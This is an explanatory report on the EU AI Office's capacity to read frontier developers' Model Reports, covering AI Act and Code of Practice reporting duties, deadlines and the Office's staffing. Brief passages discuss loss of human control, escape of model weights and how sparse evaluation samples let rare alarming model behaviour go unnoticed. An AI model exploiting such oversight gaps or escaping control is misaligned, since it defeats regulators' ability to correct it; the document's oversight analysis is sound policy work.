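# Can the EU AI Office interpret frontier AI model reports?

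## What must frontier developers report to the AI Office, and when?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for "providers", the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

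Besides overseeing frontier models, the AI Office enforces the rules for AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and employees of AI companies can send it tips through a whistleblower tool. The Office's AI Safety unit assesses the risks of the most capable models.

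A company can release a model without a license from the Office if it decides the model is safe enough, but it must then justify that decision in writing. The Office's understanding of a frontier model therefore depends heavily on the documents it receives and when they arrive.

### Which models count

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced models, and could therefore do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Because the legal test is relative, the capabilities needed to qualify rise as the most advanced models improve.

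In practice, the amount of computation used in training mostly determines which models have systemic-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines for model providers, the law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). That is a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

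A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. Companies usually know the size of a training run before it ends, so the two weeks can start before the model meets the threshold. The provider may argue in the notification that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying at that point; if not, they apply from the day the model met the threshold.

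### From Article 55 to a set of documents

Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

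Apart from the incident reports, none of this requires providers to send the Office documents regularly. Every provider keeps technical documentation under Article 53, on matters such as architecture, training data and energy use, but the Office receives it only on request. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, fills that gap. Providers can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties, and thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

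The third chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Signatories must give the Office a Safety and Security Framework, a Model Report for each model, and reports on serious incidents. The Framework is a standing document on how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models, and each Model Report applies it to a particular model. Signatories must also keep more detailed files on architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, ready in case the Office asks for them.

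None of these documents was wholly new to the industry. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the Framework to the safety policies that leading developers had already published, and the Model Report to their model cards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared such policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both descriptions can be right, because the kinds of document are familiar but the list of compulsory contents is much longer, and developers must give the regulator an unredacted copy unless national security law prevents it.

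### Who signed, and what the Office has on those who did not

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An April copy of the list had 28 names. Eight had been removed by September and one added, but the major model developers were on both lists.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety and security chapter only. It therefore owes the Office a Framework and Model Reports like any full signatory, and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

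Meta has not signed any part of the Code. When the first list came out, TechInformed reported that Meta had called the Code too restrictive. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the September list.

Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not sign the Code must still demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission says it expects the provider to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the Office starts out knowing less about it.

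For Meta, the Office can rely on the initial notification, incident reports, technical documentation on request, and Meta's own account of its measures. Meta has not committed to providing sample transcripts from each test or an update every six months. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this difference in treatment as a real incentive to sign, provided the Office enforces it visibly. The incentive must last, because a signatory may withdraw at any time.

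### The Framework: risk tiers and a forecast

A Model Report is hard to understand without the Framework, which sets the scale the provider uses to measure its own models. For each systemic risk, the provider defines systemic risk tiers, levels at which it must apply stronger safeguards. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for these tiers. The provider must define them in terms of model capabilities, though it may add other measures such as a model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. For example, a provider might define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and state what safeguards it would need once a model could do that.

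The provider must also build in a safety margin, because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the tests, or users may find a way round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the provider must not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.

The provider defines the tiers, picks the margin and decides which side of the line its model falls on. Two companies could therefore put the same ability in different tiers and both follow the Code. To compare them, a reader at the Office would first have to work out how one company's tiers correspond to the other's.

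The Framework also includes the provider's estimate, for each risk with tiers, of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other companies. The provider must include the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The estimate covers when the provider will have such a model, which can be months before anyone outside the company can use it.

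This forecast is probably the most valuable single item for a regulator that wants warning, but it has weaknesses. Although the provider must keep the Framework up to date, a full assessment of it is due only every 12 months unless something goes wrong, so a forecast could become outdated in between. The Office also receives information about future plans on the understanding that it may change. The safety chapter doesn't require anyone to check old forecasts against what happened, but the Office could do this itself because it receives each new version of a Framework with a log of changes.

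### What a Model Report contains

The contents fall under five measures. Measure 7.1 covers the model's architecture in outline, its training method and data, its capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), and how it differs from the company's other models on the market. The provider also lists the versions in use and describes the model's current and expected uses, including any in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. That last item would show the Office how much a company relies on AI to develop other models.

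The provider must add a specification of how the model is intended to behave. This must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as existing documents of this type.

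Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders had a say. The provider must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Office could watch for these conditions if they are well written, but vague ones would be almost useless to it. If one of the conditions comes true, the provider has to update the report.

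The bulk of the report falls under Measure 7.3, the risk analysis and the evidence for it. Every signatory must cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also run a structured search for other systemic risks and describe how it did so. It estimates the probability and severity of each risk, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to try to bring out everything a model can do in a test. The estimates need not be numbers. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" as an example of an acceptable qualitative score, so one company may report a probability range and another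 an adjective.

The provider must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans and across versions of the model. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers can judge for themselves what the scores mean.

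If a model does something alarming in 1 run out of 100, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The reader would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The provider must also include any particular run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but this only helps if the provider noticed the run and judged it important. The Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further random samples, though someone there would first have to suspect that there is something to look for.

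The provider must also describe each safeguard and its limits, such as the possibility that training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to spot. It must state which attackers its security is meant to keep out. These must include at least insiders, and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. The same measure requires the provider to outline, for the next six months, the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further (including the use of other AI models), how future models' capabilities may differ, and what new safeguards it plans.

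Measure 7.4 requires the provider to attach any available reports from external evaluators and outside security reviewers, or to justify having used no external evaluator. The conditions for that duty and the exceptions to it affect how much the Office relies on companies' own tests.

Measure 7.5 requires the provider to tell the Office whether the model changes the wider systemic risk landscape in ways that affect how risks should be assessed or reduced. Examples include a newly found relationship between computing power and performance that suggests performance can be improved with fewer resources, an architecture that materially improves efficiency, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow. If providers take this requirement seriously, the Office would learn when its own assumptions are out of date.

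A provider can skip external evaluation and the six-monthly updates for a new model if it justifies treating it as a "similarly safe or safer model". Compared with an already assessed model, the new one must pose no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (minor gains aside), and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. A provider may also cover several models in one report if the risk assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

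### When the documents are due

The table combines the notification deadline in the Act with the deadlines in the safety chapter of the Code.

| Document | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold | Without delay, two weeks at most | Binds signatories and non-signatories alike |
| Framework | Company approval within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before market placement | Access for the Office within five business days of approval; the same for updates |
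| Framework assessment | Every 12 months from market placement | Sooner if the provider has grounds to doubt the Framework or its own adherence to it |
| Model Report | By the time of market placement | Unredacted, save where national security law requires redaction |
| Delayed Model Report or update | Up to 15 business days late | Only if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has an interim report without delay |
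| Periodic update of the Model Report | At least every six months | Only for the provider's most capable models on the market, with three exceptions |
| Triggered update of the Model Report | Within a reasonable time; before release if the trigger is a deliberate change to the model | Access for the Office within five business days of approval |
| Incident: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Initial report; the clock starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement |
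| Incident: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | As above |
| Incident: death of a person | 10 days | As above |
| Incident: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above |
| Follow-up on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks | Continues until the provider resolves the incident |
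| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolution | Must include a root cause analysis |

A Model Report can thus reach the Office on the day the provider releases the model to the public. If the provider uses the permitted delay, the full report comes about three weeks later. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape, but not the evaluation results or the samples, so the Office could have the provider's conclusion for those three weeks without the evidence for it.

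A developer does not have to write the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will put a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A developer that often replaces its best model may therefore never write a periodic update. The Office would instead get a new Model Report each time, which is more useful but takes longer to read.

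The provider must also revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the report's justification no longer holds. These grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss, a material change in the model's abilities or tools, or a better test that shows the old results were wrong.

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a suspicion of reasonable likelihood is enough to start it. A company that needs a month to trace a break-in to its own model is not late during that month. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The first report states what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can report the root cause later. The Commission has published a template for these reports and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting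 under the EU AI Act*, makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers run some of their most capable models internally before release, and sometimes never release them. The AI Act covers these models only in part. It generally exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which cites recital 97. The duty to notify can also arise during training, and Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from sale.

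The Code's substantive requirements go further. A signatory's Framework must take into account the models the signatory is developing and using, and "use" includes the company's own use. Signatories commit to running lighter tests throughout a model's life, securing its weights until they publish or delete them, tracking serious incidents at every stage, and halting development or use if the risk is unacceptable.

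The Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, so a model it never places on the market requires no report of its own. The Office would have to learn about that model indirectly, from the forecast in the Framework, the six-month outlook in the report on another model, or the description of how the company uses its models to build new ones.

The reporting duty may still cover some unreleased models. The European Commission interprets placing a model on the market to include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a commercial product might therefore qualify. But the Commission also says that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company could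 contest this reading. For now, the duty to report is least certain for unreleased models, where early warning would matter most.

### Powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

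The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves these formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Some of the earliest Model Reports may therefore have been incomplete without any consequence for the company.

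### Confidentiality, and the use of system cards

Model Reports are confidential. Article 78 of the Act protects the information that the Office obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets, and Samwald and colleagues apply the same rules to everything that signatories send under the safety chapter. A signatory must publish a summary of its Framework and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

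Outsiders therefore fall back on system cards, in which developers publicly describe a model's tests and safeguards. A card shows which dangers a company tested for and roughly what it found, and much of that presumably appears in the Model Report too. But developers choose what to put in a card, and the Code does not require them to include random samples, conditions under which their safety case would fail, or plans for the next six months.

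The gap between the public document and the Model Report may also vary by company. A provider may deliver its Model Report through a publicly accessible link, so in principle the public document could be the report itself. It could also be a short extract from a much longer file, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

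## Who at the AI Office can read the reports, and why are such people hard to hire?

The AI Safety unit (A.3) does most of the work of judging what providers send about systemic risk. It had 38 staff in July 2026, about a quarter of the AI Office. A second unit, A.2, handles regulation and compliance and shares enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models with A.3. The other four units promote AI research, innovation and the use of AI in fields such as health, so about half of the Office's employees have little reason to read a Model Report.

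### Headcount since 2024

In early 2024, the Commission initially planned for about 100 staff, 20 of whom would transfer from elsewhere in the Commission. It planned to pay them from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects such as supercomputing, because the EU's long-term budget had no extra money for the Office. According to Kroet's *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked for details and wanted reassurance about staffing. By the end of May, the plan had grown to more than 140 people, who would be in place when the Office began work on 16 June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024).

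The Office took about two years to reach that size. In early 2025 European Business Review called it "massively understaffed", with around 30 people working on the AI Act. That May, Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* put the total at 100. By autumn it had passed 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had put the number above 140 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament.

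Journalists then published several counts within days of each other, as the enforcement powers took effect. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) has the most detailed count, which came from a Commission official. The others appeared in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report.

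| Date | Whole Office | Staff who work on the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 (plan) | | Kroet |
| May 2024 | More than 140 (plan) | | Law Society of Ireland |
| Early 2025 | About 85 | About 30 | European Business Review |
| May 2025 | 100, with 140 planned by December | | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by December | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
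| Late July 2026 | | 36 in AI Safety | The Next Web |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI Safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |
| 2 August 2026 | | 37 in AI Safety | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |
| August 2026 | | 71 in the two units together | Politis |

Ordinary turnover, or counts made a few weeks apart, could explain the spread from 36 to 38. The combined figure of 71 is the sum of 34 people in one unit and 37 in the other, so one person may have left.

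The gap between "over 40" in June and 38 in July is harder to explain. Virkkunen may have included people whom the official left out, such as trainees or experts on loan from national governments, or the unit may have lost several people in a short time. At least one, Wout Schellaert, confirmed to Politico that he had recently left. None of the published figures comes with a definition of "staff". The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* still gave the previous autumn's figure of "more than 125" in May 2026. The official's 38 is the best figure to use because it comes with a total and a count for the neighbouring unit.

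### What the staff know

Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, had asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She replied that most of the AI Safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That means at least 21 of the unit's 40 staff, but it can't mean all of them, because some of the jobs are administrative. In August 2025, for instance, the European Commission (2025) advertised for an administrative agent in A.3.

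The Commission doesn't publish the names of junior officials, but a few are known, and they are well qualified. Jan Brauner, the unit's first member, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Schellaert had consulted for OpenAI on safety evaluations in 2023. Transformer also reports that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds in 2024. These people would know how a laboratory runs an evaluation and where it might take shortcuts.

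Reading a whole Model Report takes more than that, because each of the four compulsory risks has its own science. A biologist could tell whether a test covers the step at which amateurs usually fail or only the textbook knowledge around it. A machine-learning engineer could tell whether the company gave the model good enough tools and enough computing time to show what it can do. Readers also need statistics for all four risks. If a company reports no dangerous behaviour in 50 runs of a test, a true rate of almost 6% would still produce that result one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). A reader who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude that the model never behaves dangerously.

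The best guide to the skills the Office wants is the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff that closed on 8 September. The table compares its ten sub-profiles for technology specialists with what is publicly known about the current staff.

| Subject in a Model Report | Evidence that the Office has the skill | Specialists sought for 2027 |
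|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Confirmed by Virkkunen | Cybersecurity research, assessment of offensive capability |
| Model evaluation and machine-learning engineering | Likely, from the named hires | Evaluation and red-teaming, training of large models, software engineering |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Not confirmed | Specialists who combine the field with knowledge of AI |
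| Loss of control | Not confirmed, though likely given the hires from safety research | Alignment, interpretability, loss-of-control risk |
| Harmful manipulation | Not confirmed | Social scientists who can run experiments and surveys |
| Statistics | Not confirmed | No profile of its own; experimental design and quantitative analysis appear in others |
| Forecasts of capability | Not confirmed | Forecasting, horizon scanning, capability trends |
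| Security of model weights | Likely, from the cybersecurity staff | Weight security, confidential computing, security audits |

"Not confirmed" refers only to public evidence, and the unit may well employ a biologist or two who haven't been publicly named. A job advert doesn't prove a gap either, since the Commission is also seeking more cyber specialists. But when Virkkunen was asked about technical capacity, she singled out only cybersecurity, possibly because the question followed news of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber abilities had caused alarm.

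The Office can also turn to contractors, the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. But someone on its staff has to notice something odd in a confidential report before the Office can ask an outsider about it.

### How much time could each report get?

The AI Safety unit's workload depends on how many providers have models with systemic risk and how often they release new ones. The signatory list doesn't show how many such providers there are, because it includes companies whose models are well below the threshold. Forkast, a trade outlet, reported that the Office sent information requests to over 30 providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If that is right, the unit has little more than one person per provider, but most of those companies probably don't have to submit a Model Report.

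The estimate below therefore uses three sets of assumptions. "Able to assess" means staff with a technical background, and 20 is the smallest majority of 38. A working year has 220 days. The share of time spent on reports is a guess, since the same people also follow up incidents, run or commission tests, write guidance and interview applicants.

| | Light load | Middle | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
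| Providers with systemic-risk models | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Unit staff per provider (of 38) | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| New reports and full updates per provider per year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reports and updates per year | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Staff able to assess them | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Share of their time spent on reports | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Person-days per report | 330 | 69 | 12 |

On the middle assumptions, the Office has 69 person-days for each report, which is enough to read it properly. A team of five would need nearly three weeks, and because the report may arrive on release day, the public could already be using the model during that time. On the heavy assumptions, the Office has 12 person-days per report, or about three for each of the four compulsory risks, with none left for security, safeguards or forecasts.

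Averages hide the worst shortages of staff time, though. If three of the 25 technical staff in the middle case are specialists in biology or chemistry, they have about eight days between them for each report. A single specialist would have less than three. Releases also tend to bunch, because companies respond to each other's launches. If three providers released models in the same fortnight and the Office wanted an answer by the end of it, each report would get about 42 person-days instead of 69. The unit probably has enough staff to read the reports, but the specialist a report needs may not be available in the week it arrives.

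How the Office sets its priorities matters as much as its headcount. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would move the Office towards the light column for those providers, but it would know little about the rest. The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in a letter of 18 May 2026 that the Office's resourcing did not appear "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

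### Pay and contracts

The Commission employs permanent officials, who have passed an EU-wide competition, and two kinds of fixed-term staff. Contract agents add capacity in specialised fields. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work. The employment terms below come from the Commission's 2025 and 2026 notices for the two enforcement units.

| | Contract agent | Temporary agent |
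|---|---|---|
| First contract | 1 year | 1 to 3 years |
| Longest total stay | 6 years | 5 years |
| Grade | Function group IV for specialists and lawyers, III for paralegals | AD5 by default, AD6 or AD7 possible, AD8 in very exceptional circumstances |
| Probation | 9 months | 9 months |
| Who comes first | No stated priority | Existing officials and people who have passed a competition |

Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. Staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move to Belgium may get an expatriation allowance. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, says these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, more than eight times the top of that range. András Baneth, a consultant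 on EU staffing, blames rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to offer more. The UK institute, by contrast, can pay above normal civil service rates.

No public body will match a frontier laboratory's pay, and the people who joined the Office from Google and Oxford presumably knew that. The grade and the length of the contract may matter more to someone who wants to do this work for its own sake. The European Commission (2025) advertised for a team leader in A.2 with at least five years of legal experience and four years of leading or coordinating a team. It offered outside candidates AD5 by default, the lowest grade in the advertised range. The post was for a lawyer, but the same grading rules apply to temporary agents generally.

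Fixed-term contracts also make the Office lose experienced staff. Reviewers become more useful with every Model Report they read, because they often need to compare a model with the previous one and check whether the company's earlier predictions held up. Contract agents must leave after six years at the latest, unless they find another kind of post. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told Politico that the Office needs secure contracts as well as competitive salaries.

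A competition that EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, opened in September 2026 could help. It is for 240 AI specialists and 254 cybersecurity specialists at grade AD8, with pay from €8,911, evidently per month (insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*). That comes to about €107,000 a year before allowances. The successful candidates will serve EU bodies in general, so the AI Office will have to compete for them. But under the 2025 notice's rules for temporary agents, the starting grade matches that of any new competition in the same field. If the Commission applies this rule to technical posts at the Office, outside specialists could start at AD8 instead of AD5.

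### Months of procedure

Under the 2026 call, applicants for contract agent posts register with EPSO and send an expression of interest to the AI Office. The Office keeps these in a database, which it searches whenever a post becomes vacant. It may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing the test does not entitle them to a job. Successful candidates still need a medical check and proof of their diplomas and experience. Their first contract lasts twelve months, including nine months of probation.

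Hiring takes months even when it goes well. In December 2024 the European Commission advertised posts with interviews planned for early 2025 and start dates no earlier than spring. The 2026 call closed in early September for jobs that will open at some point in 2027. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Candidates with other offers are the most likely to do this, and they are also the ones the Office most needs.

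The AD8 competition is no quicker. Candidates first take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test in their field and a written test. This is a fair way to choose among thousands of applicants for general posts, but it is poorly suited to finding someone who can tell a weak evaluation from a strong one.

### Passports, national balance and Brussels

Contract and temporary agents must be citizens of an EU country. This rules out British, American and Canadian researchers without EU citizenship, including many who have worked at the leading laboratories or at the UK institute. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical roles. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a technology think tank, says that very few people with AI expertise have European nationality, so more funding alone would not fill the posts.

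EU rules allow exceptions, but making them can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. Two years later, when the Office was looking for its Lead Scientific Adviser, the Commission said it would prefer a European, Kroet reported.

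Smaller conditions narrow the field further. The European Commission (2026) required applicants for a legal officer post, advertised in July 2026, to have a university degree of at least three years recognised by an EU country and a working knowledge of two official EU languages. Most Europeans can easily meet the language rule, since English counts, but the degree rule would exclude a gifted engineer who dropped out of university to join a start-up, a familiar background in this industry.

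Accounts differ on how much national balance affects hiring. Transformer reports that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities slowed hiring and shrank the pool of candidates. The Commission's notices encourage applications from 14 countries underrepresented among its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but add that recruitment is strictly on merit and that no post is reserved for any nationality. Baneth's view is consistent with both accounts: he doubts that there is a hard rule and thinks an unspoken political wish for variety is more likely. Such a wish can still delay a decision when the two best candidates come from the same country, but outsiders cannot measure how often this happens.

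The jobs are also based in Brussels, though the Commission allows some teleworking. Pal says that sought-after European specialists tend to go to the United States or live in cities such as London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam and Barcelona. A researcher who moved from Paris to Brussels would leave a city with many AI companies for a contract that may end after a year, and their partner might have to give up a job.

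### Departures

At least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. Grosse-Holz moved the other way, from the institute to the Office. Schellaert joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026.

A few departures a year would be normal in any office of this size, but they do more harm at the AI Office because Model Reports are confidential. Someone who has studied a company's last three reports and talked to its engineers leaves with knowledge that an outside recruit can't have learned from public sources, so the successor has to start again from the files.

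### Two empty posts at the top

When the Office opened in June 2024, it had filled all its senior positions except two, the head of the AI Safety unit and the Lead Scientific Adviser (Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024)). These are the senior posts that matter most for reading technical reports.

Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) reported an early rumour that the unit would be led by Dragoș Tudorache, who had been one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, but he did not get the job. More than 100 days after the Office's creation, both posts were still empty, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole Office, was running the unit herself. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* contrasted this with the American AI Safety Institute, which had hired the well-known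 alignment researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in a similar time.

*Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission chose Delescluse in December 2025, 18 months after the launch. He took over in January. He is a long-serving Commission official who has worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no specific background in AI safety. His experience as an official may partly make up for this, because the head of a unit has to get decisions through the Commission. But the gap means that the unit depends on others for its scientific judgement.

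The adviser was supposed to supply some of that judgement, but the Commission took even longer to fill that post. It advertised the job in November and December 2024 and received "dozens of applications", but the post was still vacant a year later. By the start of August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor in Oxford's computer science department. It gave no starting date in its announcement, so the vacancy lasted between 18 and 26 months.

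The job also looks broader than the one advertised. The advert was for someone to focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, in close collaboration with the AI Safety unit. When the Commission announced Abate's appointment, it also gave him "innovation and adoption". How much of his time goes to Model Reports will depend on what work the Office assigns him.

Both posts were empty when the Code of Practice was finished and when the duties it covers began to apply. The unit had no permanent head for at least the first four months in which a Model Report could have arrived, and the Office probably had no Lead Scientific Adviser for most of the first year. If the Office formed habits in that period about how closely to read reports and what to query, it did so without the two people meant to set the standard.

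### The posts proposed for 2027

The Commission official who spoke to Soares called the AI Office's 38 additional posts a proposal that still had to go through the 2027 budget procedure. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (31 July 2026) was therefore premature in describing the Office as expanding by 38 people, who would now begin to monitor AI companies. The AI Safety unit happens to have 38 staff already, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

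The call for contract agents is very probably for the same expansion. In it, the European Commission estimates about 40 jobs over 2027, in A.2 and A.3, to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The size, year and purpose match, and this recruitment also depends on the budget, since the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel it. Adding the 38 and the 40 together would therefore most likely count the same people twice. The EU normally adopts its budget for the coming year in November or December, so the posts were still proposals in early October 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in the EU were still attacking the Commission over the resources it gives to enforcement.

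If all the posts are filled, the two units will grow from about 72 people to about 110. Not all the new staff will read Model Reports. The call covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, and the Commission hasn't published how many posts are for each group. The operations staff could still help, because their tasks include tracking each provider's correspondence and flagging missed deadlines and inconsistencies.

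The Commission asked for the new posts so that the Office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", which go well beyond frontier models. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the Commission proposed a wider role for the Office in supervising AI systems and large online platforms. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission would also organise tests of some high-risk systems before they reach the market. The officials who review biological risk assessments could therefore also have to deal with chatbots that fail to label their images.

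If 20 of the new recruits were technical specialists who joined the AI Safety unit and spent half their time on reports, each report in the middle case above would get about 124 person-days instead of 69. If the number of reports also doubled, each would get about 62.

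## Can the AI Office test a frontier model itself?

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to compel a company to open a model for testing. By early November 2026, no evaluation under Article 92 had become public. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two frontier models that autumn, but with the developers' agreement.

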